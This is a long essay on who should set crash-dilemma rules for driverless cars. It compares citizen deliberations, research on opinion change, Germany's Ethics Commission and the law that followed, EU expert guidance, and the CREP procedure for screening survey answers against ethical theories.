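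When participants voted on a list of concerns, they consistently ranked equipment failure, hacking, and cars that fail to react to the unexpected near the top. They seemed more afraid that a car would fail to detect someone than that it would detect them and choose to hit them. This supports the complaint that crash dilemmas distract from ordinary safety, although the organisers supplied the list.

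In January 2018, the consultancy Missions Publiques held a one-day debate in five regions of France. The 361 participants received a magazine beforehand, watched a video before each session and answered nearly 50 questions on subjects from personal data to flying taxis (Mathieu, Ferrando and colleagues, *Moving on*, 2019). About 70% began with little or no knowledge of the topic.

The organisers then took the format abroad. Missions Publiques' *International Citizens' Dialogue on Driverless Mobility* lists 17 territories in nine countries for the 2019 round. *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* (Chng, Kong and colleagues, 2021) analyses sessions with 945 people in 15 cities. People in every city were optimistic, but they trusted vehicles less as the level of automation increased.

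AustriaTech's *Globaler BürgerInnen-Dialog zu Automatisierter Mobilität* (2019) covers one-day Austrian sessions in which 169 people in five cities met in groups of five or six to compare four futures for transport. Three quarters found a future built around public transport very desirable, while 3% said the same of privately owned driverless cars. The fears they named included "ethics", along with dozens of others such as cost, surveillance and unemployment.

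*A participatory journey about Connected and Automated Vehicles promises* describes seven focus groups and a larger discussion event that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre held in three European countries on social and ethical questions about these vehicles. *What Type of Self-Driving Vehicle Do Citizens Imagine?*, a 2025 article, reports on a dialogue in five European countries that, unlike the Moral Machine, used quotas to reserve a quarter of the places for people over 65 and a fifth for people with conditions that affect their mobility.

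The organizers of these events do not seem to have asked participants the crash question. The unplanned conversations in the British workshops came closest to addressing it. The events therefore provide good evidence of how people who have studied driverless transport feel about sharing cars, insurance and data, but almost none of whether they think a car should spare the girl or the grandmother.

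A deliberative poll on that question wouldn't be hard to design. Organisers could ask a random sample of people which rule they favour, with options that include staying on course and choosing at random. Engineers would then explain what the sensors can detect, and advocates for children and for older people would criticise each rule. Participants would discuss the rules and answer the questions again, while a control group would answer the same questions without the discussion. If support for favouring children stood at 59% beforehand, as in the small study by Paulo and colleagues, the second questionnaire would show whether it held after participants had discussed the rule with older people.

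### Who sets the scene

Everyone in a mini-public reads the same briefing, so an error in it affects everyone. The Meta forum had 166 small groups, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, but they didn't test arguments independently because they all started from the same briefing. If the voters in the hill town had studied a leaflet that called hard braking the safest response to any obstacle, a month of debate would probably have made them more confident that it was.

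The way organisers presented the topic may have influenced participants' views. In the British workshops, participants assumed that a driverless vehicle needs a constant internet connection, and they worried about being stranded when the signal failed. McCool thinks they probably got this idea from the dialogue's focus on *connected* vehicles, and adds that nobody substantiated or challenged it. She also suggests that the early material on shared cars may have led people to associate driverless technology with losing their own car. In the international dialogue, trust fell at higher levels of automation, perhaps partly because the organisers presented the levels as a series of steps.

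McCool is also unusually open about the agenda. The organisers originally planned to ask what role the government should play in developing and introducing the technology. After talking to policy officials and others, they gave that question a lower priority to make room for shared ownership. This meant less attention to a question about the role of the public body that had commissioned the dialogue. The organisers may have had good reasons, and they still recorded what people said about the government's responsibility when it came up.

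Many sponsors also want a particular result. The foreword to the British dialogue argues that the full benefits of self-driving vehicles depend on public trust, and AustriaTech openly hopes in its preface that dialogue will increase acceptance. Partners in the French debate included the insurer Allianz, the transport operator Keolis and the aircraft maker Airbus, and flying taxis were on the agenda. None of this shows that anyone distorted the results. The Austrian participants were cool towards private driverless cars, which is unlikely to have pleased a carmaker, and the British participants' views on safety became more mixed as they learned more. But a sponsor who wants acceptance can still shape a discussion by asking how to introduce a technology without asking whether to introduce it.

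Researchers could test how much the briefing matters by having two teams with opposite views each write one, assigning the two briefings to groups at random, and comparing the groups' answers to the second questionnaire. Widely different answers would mean that participants were mostly repeating what they had read, while similar answers would greatly weaken that objection.

### What makes people change their minds

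A change of opinion makes a judgment more credible only if good reasons produced it. People may also move towards the group's average because disagreeing is unpleasant, and researchers can't distinguish these causes if their questionnaire records only the average.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, look for a difference in who moved. They measure *opinion mixing*, the extent to which deliberation changes the order of participants from the strongest supporter of a proposal to its strongest opponent. Suppose four people rate the proposal that cars should favour children on a scale from 0 to 10:

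| | Before | After, if everyone drifts to the middle | After, if people reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Marta | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Ines | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Tom | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The last two columns contain the same four numbers, so the average and the spread are identical. In the drift, everyone has moved halfway to the group's average and kept their place in the order. In the other column, Owen has developed doubts and Tom has come round. Goyal and colleagues capture this with a standard statistic, Kendall's τ, which compares people two at a time:

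τ = (pairs still in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Four people make six pairs. In the drift case, all six pairs keep their order, so τ = 6/6 = 1. When people reconsider, three pairs keep their order and three reverse, so τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0. A lower τ means more mixing.

Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two deliberative polls that Meta ran with Stanford, the poll on chatbots and an earlier one on virtual worlds with 6,342 participants in 32 countries. Participants' opinions mixed more than the controls' on 93% of the questions about chatbots and 97% of the questions about virtual worlds. The controls' opinions tended to converge when they answered again without deliberating, whereas the participants' opinions converged on some issues and spread apart on others. A simple drift towards agreement therefore can't explain how the participants' opinions changed.

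The comparison with the controls matters because people who answer carelessly will change places with others between two questionnaires even if their views haven't changed. The controls also answered twice, so this ordinary instability should affect both groups. But deliberation may make some people's answers less stable. A participant who has heard six good arguments on each side may feel torn and answer 4 on Sunday and 7 on Tuesday. Mixing would then reflect confusion as well as persuasion. A third questionnaire a few weeks later would help to separate the two, as the third round did in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's trolley study.

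Goyal and colleagues also examined 6,232 statements from a 2021 deliberation among 617 participants at American colleges, split into 116 small groups. They had a language model rate each statement for the position it supported, how well the speaker justified it, and whether it was new to the discussion. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it. This link was stronger where speakers gave better justifications, but new points had no comparable effect.

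Two details weaken this as evidence that people respond to reasons. The ratings counted examples and anecdotes as justification, so a vivid story about a neighbour's child could score well, and it might move a group for the same reason a picture of a child does. The event also had no control group, and nobody assigned good arguments to some rooms and bad ones to others. Paxton, Ungar and Greene varied argument quality, but on a much odder topic. Goyal and colleagues say their analysis can't establish causes.

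Their data don't rule out group pressure either. People who never spoke on a topic also moved towards the view that others in their room had expressed, though a little less. They may have been listening carefully or just going along. Goyal and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's finding that like-minded people become more extreme when they deliberate together. They also cite a review of 80 papers, in which about as many reported more polarisation as reported less. Organisers of deliberative polls try to reduce the danger by assigning people to groups at random and measuring each person's opinion separately. Members of an assembly have to defend their views in front of the others until the text is finished, which makes giving in more tempting.

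Another way to find the cause is to remove the group. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and asked three quarters of them to discuss a policy topic with one of six AI chatbots. The other quarter talked to a chatbot about travel. The policy topics came from four earlier deliberative polls and covered 65 proposals on taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. Policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

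The average shifts after these conversations tended to be in the same direction as those after the original deliberations. People who had chatted about travel showed no sign of this pattern. Ten minutes with a source of facts and arguments might therefore produce some of the same change as a weekend of deliberation with fellow citizens, which suggests that information accounts for part of the effect.

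One difference was that deliberation in the original polls reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the gap was practically unchanged (+0.03) after the conversations with chatbots. Perhaps people move toward their opponents' views only when they meet them. But the polls dated from 2019 to 2023 and had different participants and much longer discussions, so the absence of opponents is only one possible explanation. The chatbots may also have learned from published reports of those polls, which would explain some of the agreement between the two sets of results.

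Hewitt and colleagues treat deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether chatbots influence people in a healthy way. That is reasonable for their purpose, but their study can't show that deliberation improves judgments because they assume it does. The British dialogue offers more modest evidence. Participants who heard specialists explain how insurance and liability would work stopped worrying about these issues, while those who didn't stayed worried. The specialists weren't assigned at random, but the first group had learned facts that gave them good reason to worry less, such as that Parliament had already passed a law on the subject.

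### The people who stayed at home

Suppose that 59% of the participants in a deliberative poll on crashes favour sparing children at the start, but only 40% do at the end, and that a government then orders cars to ignore age. Owen, a citizen who wasn't invited to take part, still thinks cars should spare children, and he wants to know why the revised opinions of a few hundred strangers should override his view.

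The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that governments shouldn't simply follow the participants' conclusions. Before deliberating, the participants could claim to speak for the public because they thought much as it did. The more deliberation changes their views, the less they resemble the people they represent. If the government follows them anyway, it asks everyone else to defer blindly to a group whose reasoning they never shared. Lafont thinks this undermines democracy, since citizens should live under laws they can see reasons to accept.

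Fishkin's account of the polls' purpose suggests that the participants represent what people like Owen would think if they had a weekend, a balanced briefing and experts to question, not what Owen thinks now. Owen would presumably rather be governed by his informed opinion than by one he formed in four seconds, just as he would want his doctor to follow the wishes he would have after hearing the diagnosis.

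The comparison with the doctor is imperfect because a doctor can usually explain the diagnosis and then ask, while the poll only estimates what Owen would say and what people like him would say on average. After deliberation, 40% of the participants still wanted to spare children, and Owen might have been among them. The reply therefore supports treating the result as a strong recommendation to Owen and to parliament, but it doesn't show that he has consented to anything.

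An assembly's written reasons would help here, because Owen could judge them for himself. If the government published the reasons, allowed a few months of public argument and then put the rule to a vote in parliament, he would not have to defer blindly to anyone. His side might still lose. The rule would get its democratic authority from a parliament he can help vote out, and the assembly would have contributed better reasons.

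A trial jury can bind defendants who didn't choose it because a law that citizens can change gives it that power. The deliberations on AI and driverless vehicles were consultations with no comparable mandate. Weinberg notes a recurrent complaint that citizens in such exercises make recommendations and nobody can trace what became of them. A company still chooses its own rule, whether it adopts the one a mini-public recommends or quietly ignores it.

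## What rules have expert commissions written, and on what authority?

Since 2021, German law has forbidden driverless cars from weighing people's lives by their personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. The ban originated with a commission of 14 experts who worked on the ethics of automated driving for about nine months. Their account of their work doesn't mention a survey or a public consultation.

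### How the German commission worked

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), lists 20 rules. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. Most of the other members were professors, among them lawyers, a philosopher and a business ethicist. The commission also included an auxiliary bishop, a former federal prosecutor, the heads of the national motorists' club and the federation of consumer organisations, and a senior executive each from Daimler and Volkswagen.

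The members divided the work among five groups. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the group on unavoidable harm. The full commission met five times in Berlin and went for test drives in experimental cars. In January 2017 it questioned outside experts, including an engineer, a data protection official and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke about dilemmas.

The members had the facts, the time and the opposing arguments that Owen lacked at the bus stop. But they didn't meet all of Rawls's conditions, because he excluded judges who stand to gain from a decision, and two members worked for companies that would have to follow the rules.

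### People, animals and property

Rule 7 puts human life first. A car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person.

The commission knew that such a simple rule can go wrong. A car that spares a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and one that damages the power grid might black out a city and injure many more people. The members still chose the simple rule over a better one that would require a car to foresee the consequences of a blackout, because engineers can build the simple rule and it prevents the most harm in most cases.

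The commission ranks animals between people and things. When no person is at risk, a car should accept ordinary property damage to protect a highly developed animal, for example by hitting a fence rather than a dog. The commission's reason is that animals can suffer, but it first remarks that people treat them differently from property "purely intuitively". As Savulescu and colleagues would expect, experts also start from intuitions.

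### One life against another

Rule 8 concerns real dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission says that nobody can standardise these decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but she isn't necessarily culpable. A court judges her afterwards in light of her particular circumstances, and the commission doubts that anyone can turn such judgments into general instructions beforehand. It suggests that a public agency should study accidents and draw lessons from them.

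The commission also worries about who makes the choice. It imagines a driver on a hillside road who can either go over a cliff or risk killing children playing ahead. In an ordinary car she decides whether to risk her own life, but in an automated car a programmer has already decided for her. Even if he chose correctly, she has lost control over a matter of life and death. This is a real loss, although the children have no say in either case.

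Rule 8 is a good reason not to copy court verdicts into software, but engineers still have to choose what the car does. If they give it no special instruction for the hillside, they are choosing its default behavior, such as braking in its lane. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* traces part of the problem to the cases lawyers use. The commission cites Hans Welzel, a German criminal lawyer who in 1951 imagined a railway official diverting a runaway wagon from a full passenger train onto three workers. Welzel wanted to know whether the official was to blame afterwards, but answering that doesn't settle what every car should do, which a legislature has to decide in advance.

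### Personal features and numbers

Rule 9 contains four separate instructions:

- When an accident is unavoidable, a car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

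The second and third instructions seem to conflict, because a car that reduces the number of victims will sometimes hit one person instead of two. The commission tries to reconcile them by looking at when someone makes the choice.

The commission begins with a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the military shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would turn them into mere instruments. The commission concedes that lawyers and philosophers dispute this ruling but says that lawmakers should observe it.

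A programmer's situation is different because she doesn't know who the victims will be. The commission compares her rule to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Beforehand, a rule that minimises casualties is in the interest even of the people it later kills, provided that it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". This resembles the veil-of-ignorance exercise, in which people favoured saving nine over one when they might be any of the ten.

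The proviso that everyone's risk must fall equally is hard to satisfy. Suppose a town has ten crashes a year in which a car must hit either someone walking alone or a couple. If the cars choose at random, five lone walkers and ten members of couples will die in an average year. If the cars always minimise deaths, ten lone walkers will die. The total falls from 15 to ten, but twice as many lone walkers die, and widows who walk alone may reasonably say that the rule was never in their interest. The commission could reply that they would still be safer than among human drivers if automated cars prevented enough other crashes, but that would not show that their risk had fallen as much as everyone else's.

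The members couldn't agree on cases in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. Requiring the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable to them, but they recommended further study. Lin's crash is one of these cases, since the girl and the grandmother both die if the car does nothing. Minimising deaths would require the car to swerve, but the ban on personal features would forbid it to choose the direction by age, so an engineer would need some other way to choose between left and right.

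The rules are also unclear about passengers. The commission says that no one may require a car's user to sacrifice his own life, but also that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice bystanders. If a car can save its passenger only by driving onto a pavement, the last instruction in Rule 9 seems to protect the person on the pavement. But the commission doesn't explain whether a pedestrian crossing the road counts as a bystander or as part of the traffic.

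### Where the experts and the clicks disagree

The three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine concerned species, numbers and age. The commission fully shares only the first.

| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| A person or a pet | Strongly favoured the person | The person comes first |
| More people or fewer | Strongly favoured the larger group | Cars may be programmed to reduce injuries in general, but must not offset lives |
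| Young or old | Spared the young about three times in four | Age must not count |
| Woman or man | Slightly favoured the woman | Gender must not count |

The disagreement about gender mostly disappears when people can choose equal treatment, but age is more difficult. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. In Paulo and colleagues' survey, which spelled out what the car would do instead, fewer than half chose an impartial rule. A minister could therefore honestly cite one survey in favour of the ban on using age and the other against it.

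The commission's published explanation of Rule 9 does not settle the question. It deals with numbers and never discusses age separately, so it gives the question less attention than Marta and the man of 79 did. Its argument about numbers could also be used against the ban on considering age. If a rule is acceptable because it was in everyone's interest before anyone knew who would be hit, then Owen's case for sparing children has the same form, though it faces the same objection about today's pensioners.

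### From the report into law

On 23 August 2017, about two months after the commission finished, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021, parliament added provisions on driverless vehicles to the Road Traffic Act, whose current text is the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The provisions were still in force after an amendment of May 2026.

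Under these provisions, a driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh those lives further by personal features.

Parliament kept Rule 7 and the best-known part of Rule 9, but left out the ban on offsetting victims. The law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that the act doesn't explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. A car that hits one person to avoid two therefore doesn't obviously break this provision, although the constitutional ruling may limit what a manufacturer can do.

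The act also has no rule for choosing between two individuals. A car that always brakes in its lane would comply, and so would one that chose at random, since neither considers who the people are. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* criticises this reluctance to decide and argues that the law should resolve such dilemmas. If a company settles the cases the act leaves open, it will be deciding about strangers' lives without anyone's authorisation.

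Part of the commission's advice on learning from accidents became law. The vehicle's owner must store data about accidents and near misses, and the motor transport authority may pass non-personal data to universities for accident research. These records could eventually show how often cars face choices between people, which neither the commission nor the Moral Machine could measure.

### Europe's experts and the wider rules

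The European Commission set up its own group of 14 experts in 2019, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine. This made the group a likely place for survey results to enter official rules.

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) cite the Moral Machine article in a note to their definition of a dilemma, but their recommendations on crashes don't rely on the article's results. They acknowledge the German commission's ban on using age and gender, and treat a dilemma as an extreme case of distributing risk, which cars do all the time.

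Suppose cyclists account for 5% of the hours people spend on the road but 15% of the deaths, three times their share of the traffic. Under the group's recommendations, regulators may require cars to reduce such disparities, for instance by slowing down near cyclists or leaving them more room, as long as the total harm to other road users doesn't rise. A car could also take extra care around children, who move unpredictably, and wheelchair users, who can't get out of the way quickly.

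If the car has followed these principles throughout and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma, the group considers its behaviour in the crash acceptable by default. This gives engineers more guidance than Rule 8, and it moves the hard choice earlier. A car that always keeps further from a child than from an adult treats people differently by age, although the group insists that correcting an inequality in safety doesn't mean valuing one life more than another.

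The German ban probably allows this extra care because it applies only when a danger to human life is unavoidable. But Bonnefon and colleagues admit that it may be hard to tell when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. If a car moves left to give a child more room and then hits a man when its brakes fail, the child's age helped determine who was hit, even though the software never compared their lives.

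Germany also admits driverless cars approved under a 2022 EU implementing regulation. As adopted, that regulation contains the same ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics. It also forbids putting the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of the protection of those outside. Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving, published in 2025, lists functions for avoiding accidents among its general requirements.

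None of the German and EU rules ranks people by age, gender or status. The European group comes closest to using such features, but to justify more careful driving rather than to choose a victim. None of the rules is based on survey results either. The German commission finished before the Moral Machine's results appeared, but the notes to its discussion of dilemmas refer mainly to lawyers and philosophers. The later bodies did not use the results, although they were available by then.

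### Why one might trust the experts

An expert body can know facts that change the answer. A survey respondent who wants the state to sacrifice one innocent person for five others may never have heard of the Constitutional Court's ruling. The German commission also knew that cars couldn't yet reliably predict the harm each manoeuvre would cause, whereas the Moral Machine showed its visitors outcomes in which the deaths were certain.

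A second advantage is that the commission published reasons. It explained that minimising casualties must lower everyone's risk equally, so a reader can ask whether that holds for people who walk alone. Nobody can examine Owen's tap in this way. But the commission didn't give a reason for every rule in its report, including the one on age.

Some defenders of experts think public preferences are the wrong kind of thing to consult. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the British bioethicist John Harris rejects every step of what he sees as the reasoning behind the Moral Machine. In his account, researchers find out what the public would prefer, present the result as popular acceptance, treat that acceptance as a moral licence, and conclude that they may program cars to kill some people to save others.

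He is right about the licence. If 80% of a town agree that a car may kill Tom to save its passenger, Tom still hasn't agreed. But the Moral Machine team usually makes the more modest claim that officials should know what the public thinks, so the objection applies better to the voting program and to the passage about machines that "unerringly follow" a community's preferences. The objection also applies to experts, because fourteen professors and executives can't license Tom's death by agreeing on it either.

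In *Programming Away Human Rights and Responsibilities?* (2020), Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler call the Moral Machine's data philosophically useful but argue that using the findings to develop principles for machines would violate human rights law and human dignity. On this view, experts report existing limits on a car's rule rather than create new ones. Those limits protect people whom a majority would be willing to sacrifice, such as the old or the homeless, and would give them little protection if a vote could remove them.

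The objection is strong against a rule that prefers executives to homeless people, but weaker as a case against every rule that mentions age, because equal dignity doesn't obviously forbid giving everyone the same protection in childhood. Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler also cite the German commission's rules in support, and Lütge was a member of that commission. Their argument therefore has to rest mainly on human rights law, because citing the rules can't show that they are right.

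### Why citizens might refuse

Moral experts disagree about the question on which the public would most like guidance. The German members split over whether the number of lives at stake should matter, and their starting point, the hijacked-plane judgment, is controversial even among German lawyers. A utilitarian would completely reject the ban on offsetting lives. Philosophical training doesn't remove simpler weaknesses either, since professional philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases depend on the order in which they read the cases.

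Whoever appoints a commission can therefore influence its conclusions by choosing its members. A minister who wanted cars to minimise deaths could appoint more utilitarians. The German commission included carmakers and a motorists' club, but no member held a post in an organisation for pedestrians, cyclists, disabled people or the elderly. Thirteen of the 14 members were men. The rules don't appear to favour the car industry, because they forbid those who create traffic risks to sacrifice "non-involved" people. Still, a member who crosses roads in a wheelchair might have asked what "non-involved" means before the text was final.

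The man of 79 may be content with the result, but Marta isn't. She thinks cars should spare children, and a commission she didn't choose has ruled this out with very little explanation. Lafont's complaint about blind deference applies even more clearly to her than to people outside a citizens' assembly, because an assembly at least starts out resembling the public. The Moral Machine team also warned that people who reject the rule may refuse to use the cars.

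The usual reply is that experts only advise and elected representatives decide. Marta can vote against a government that adopts a bad rule, and she can read the report to find out why it did so. Germany's elected chamber of parliament, the Bundestag (2021), heard outside experts at a public hearing on 3 May before it passed the law. It also left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims, which showed that it wasn't bound to copy the commission's text.

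This gives the German ban on personal features a democratic authority that neither a commission nor a website could give it, though a weaker one than a vote on the ban alone would provide. The committee report on the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, presents the law mainly as a way to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. Members voted on a package that had a few lines on dilemmas among provisions on permits, supervision and data. A member who thought children should have priority might still have voted for it to allow driverless shuttles into service.

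The reply is also weaker for the European rules. The expert group's report expresses only its authors' views, and the European Commission, rather than the directly elected European Parliament, adopted the implementing regulation. The group seems to recognise this difficulty, since it asks for a public debate about how cars should distribute risk and what its advice on dilemmas implies.

Legislation can still leave moral decisions to manufacturers, as it does in Germany. Parliament has ruled out weighing people by personal features, but it hasn't said how a car should weigh a 10% chance of killing one person against a 50% chance of injuring two, so the manufacturer's engineers have to set those weights. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the legal conditions, and the motor transport authority then grants the permit.

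## Can survey answers be screened and combined with deliberation and expertise?

The German commission wrote its rules without consulting a survey, while the Moral Machine collected millions of answers without discussion. Savulescu and colleagues want governments to use both surveys and deliberation. They trust neither public preferences nor moral theory alone to determine the rules, so they propose *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (CREP), a procedure that screens survey data and then tests them against ethical theories.

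### How the procedure works

Suppose a transport ministry wants to know whether a car may take age into account. Under CREP, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It collects the public's views from large surveys and, where feasible, from focus groups and citizens' juries. It also gathers statements by expert bodies and relevant research.
2. It screens the answers. It discards any that depend on wording, the order of the questions or a passing mood, checks that people understood the question and had time to reflect, and makes sure that the sample reflects the whole population. It gives extra weight to views that experts and the public share, and to what people do over what they say.
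3. It compares the remaining answers with several ethical theories, along with more specific principles and official guidelines. The more of these a public preference fits, the stronger its claim to become policy.
4. Policymakers deliberate with ethicists, lawyers, engineers and members of the public, and recommend a policy, which then enters the ordinary democratic process.

The citizens deliberate first so that their conclusions can constrain the experts. The policymakers are meant to represent the public, working from its intuitions rather than their own.

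With his sister, Owen could give up either his judgment about the girl or her principle that age never matters, and he expected to go back and forth several times. In CREP, policymakers check how well a public judgment fits each theory as it stands. They don't revise the theories, because they need a policy and can't wait for philosophers to agree. This is practical, but it gives up one of the main reasons for listening to first answers, which is that a firm judgment about a case can show that a theory is wrong. Public judgments have a weaker influence in CREP, because policymakers may only use them to give some theories more weight than others when theories conflict, favoring those that better match what the public thinks.

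CREP also doesn't require citizens to reach an equilibrium themselves. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* describes a more demanding model, in which people filter their own judgments, formulate principles and adjust the two to each other. The members of a society then come to share the results through collective deliberation. Marta and the man of 79 couldn't complete this process in several weeks. CREP is faster because officials reflect on everyone's behalf, but Owen may end up with a rule he has never thought about.

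### Four preferences and three theories

Savulescu and colleagues try out the procedure on three preferences from the Moral Machine: saving larger groups, saving the young and saving women. They also try it on a preference for saving people without disabilities, which the website didn't measure.

They compare each preference with three theories. On the Kantian view, human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. They cite the German ban on personal features as an example. Utilitarians choose whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualists, in a simplified version of Rawls's theory, choose the rule that people would want if they didn't know who they would be in the crash.

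| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Conclusion of Savulescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | Give each person an equal chance | Save more people | Save more people | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | Ignore age | Save the young | Probably save the young if the age gap is large | Large gaps may count, after more deliberation and research |
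| Women over men | Ignore sex | Ignore sex | Ignore sex | Reject, however popular |
| Non-disabled over disabled | Ignore disability | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Count only very severe disability | Very severe disability may count; the rest needs better data |

The utilitarian verdict on disability depends on facts that most people get wrong. Disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, while other people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if disabled. A contractualist who did not know whether she would be the blind person or the sighted one could reasonably prefer a coin toss to decide who is saved. But if one of the two were permanently unconscious, she would want the conscious person saved.

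On age, Savulescu and colleagues rely partly on an earlier survey about scarce intensive care for infants. Respondents favoured the infant who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when one would live 40 years and the other 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might therefore save a child of ten over a person of 80, but toss a coin between people of ten and 20. This goes well beyond the survey, which was about how long infants would live and in which the coin-toss case had a gap of one year, not ten.

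This use of the survey also counts the public's answers twice. The answers help determine what contractualists should conclude about age, and that conclusion then counts as independent support for the public's preference. Norman Daniels warned against this kind of support in his account of wide reflective equilibrium.

The utilitarian and contractualist verdicts aren't very independent of each other either. Someone who doesn't know who she will be and wants the best odds will nearly always choose what a utilitarian would. Savulescu and colleagues themselves cite the veil-of-ignorance experiment by Huang, Greene and Bazerman as evidence that the two kinds of choice often match. Agreement between the two theories may therefore provide little more support than the verdict of one alone.

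Even the unanimous verdict on sex is open to doubt. Owen found that a rule favouring whoever has more years left also favours women over men of the same age. Utilitarians should therefore slightly favour women. Savulescu and colleagues say that utilitarians would ignore sex to the extent that it isn't reliably linked to well-being, but they don't discuss life expectancy. They could reply that small differences shouldn't count, but a strict utilitarian can't accept that.

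It is also unclear why the conclusions about numbers and age differ. In both cases, two theories and a strong public preference conflict with the Kantian view. The reason may be that public support for saving the larger group is more secure. In the infant survey, 107 of 109 respondents chose to save five rather than one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin.

### What the screening missed

Savulescu and colleagues judge the Moral Machine data fairly robust. They accept the Moral Machine team's defence of its skewed sample. On framing, they note that people who relied on written descriptions answered like those who relied on pictures. They conclude that respondents' answers are "close enough to their considered judgments".

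This is generous by their own standards, because the website neither encouraged visitors to reflect nor checked that they understood the pictures. The written descriptions were optional, so the comparison can't show how they would have affected people who skipped them.

More seriously, Savulescu and colleagues don't mention Bigman and Gray's finding that most people choose equal treatment when they can, either in the text or in any of their 73 footnotes. The finding appeared in 2020, and Savulescu and colleagues revised their article in December of that year.

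A screen for framing effects might not have caught the problem. Savulescu and colleagues describe such effects as inconsistent answers to scenarios that are the same in substance. A person who answers differently when the options change isn't inconsistent in this way. Forced-choice data could therefore pass every test for effects of wording, order and mood and still record only people's second preferences.

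To catch this, the ministry would have to test the options as well as the wording. It could let a random half of respondents choose equal treatment or abstain, and see whether the most popular answer changed. It would have to state what the car would do under each extra option, since support for ignoring age fell when researchers did so. The ministry should also ask some of the same people the same questions again a few weeks later.

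The omission makes little difference to the conclusion about gender, because Savulescu and colleagues reject the gender preference on theoretical grounds. It matters much more for age, where the theories disagree, because CREP gives public preferences more influence in such cases. The survey results may therefore determine the outcome for age, even though the majority's answer depends on which options the survey offers.

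A stricter screen would have drawbacks too. If a ministry kept only people who never changed an answer, it might lose nine-tenths of its respondents, as the larger kidney experiment would have, and the rest probably wouldn't represent the public. It could instead drop the questions on which people changed their answers, but those tend to be the disputed questions it wanted help with.

Officials' moral views may also influence what they screen out. Savulescu and colleagues reply that inconsistency is a fault whatever theory one holds, and that nobody needs a theory to dismiss an answer based on skin colour. That reply works for those cases, but they also suggest that people who see disability as a mere difference might screen out the preference for non-disabled people as prejudice before testing it. An official who considered any use of age to be prejudice could likewise remove Owen's answer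 before applying the theories to it.

The rule of preferring what people do to what they say is also doubtful. Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The two figures come from different groups of women and publications 20 years apart, which may explain part of the gap. Even a real gap wouldn't prove that the stated view was insincere, because people sometimes act against their moral beliefs. With cars, the rule could favour the answer that Savulescu and colleagues reject, since they want the law to overrule buyers who prefer a car that protects its passengers.

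### Who chooses the theories

A ministry could test survey answers against principles the public already holds, which would make the result easier to accept. Savulescu and colleagues put more weight on theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, because popular principles can be pernicious. They also warn that policymakers may appeal to whichever theory suits their preconceptions, and a ministry using CREP would face the same temptation when choosing which theories to include.

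Adding one theory can change the result. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, acknowledges that a fuller exercise would use more than three theories, and discusses John Harris's fair innings view, which puts the cut-off at about 70, as Owen's principle did. If we add this view, three of the four theories favour saving a girl of eight over a woman of 80. Between a man of 35 and a man of 50, however, the theories split two against two, because the utilitarian and probably the contractualist favour the younger man, while the other two theories treat the men equally.

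Savulescu also considers the idea that death is worst for people in the middle of their most important projects. He presents this as a possible reason to favour younger people, but it gives the most value to the lives of people in their 30s or 40s. A car that followed this idea would save a woman of 35 before a girl of eight.

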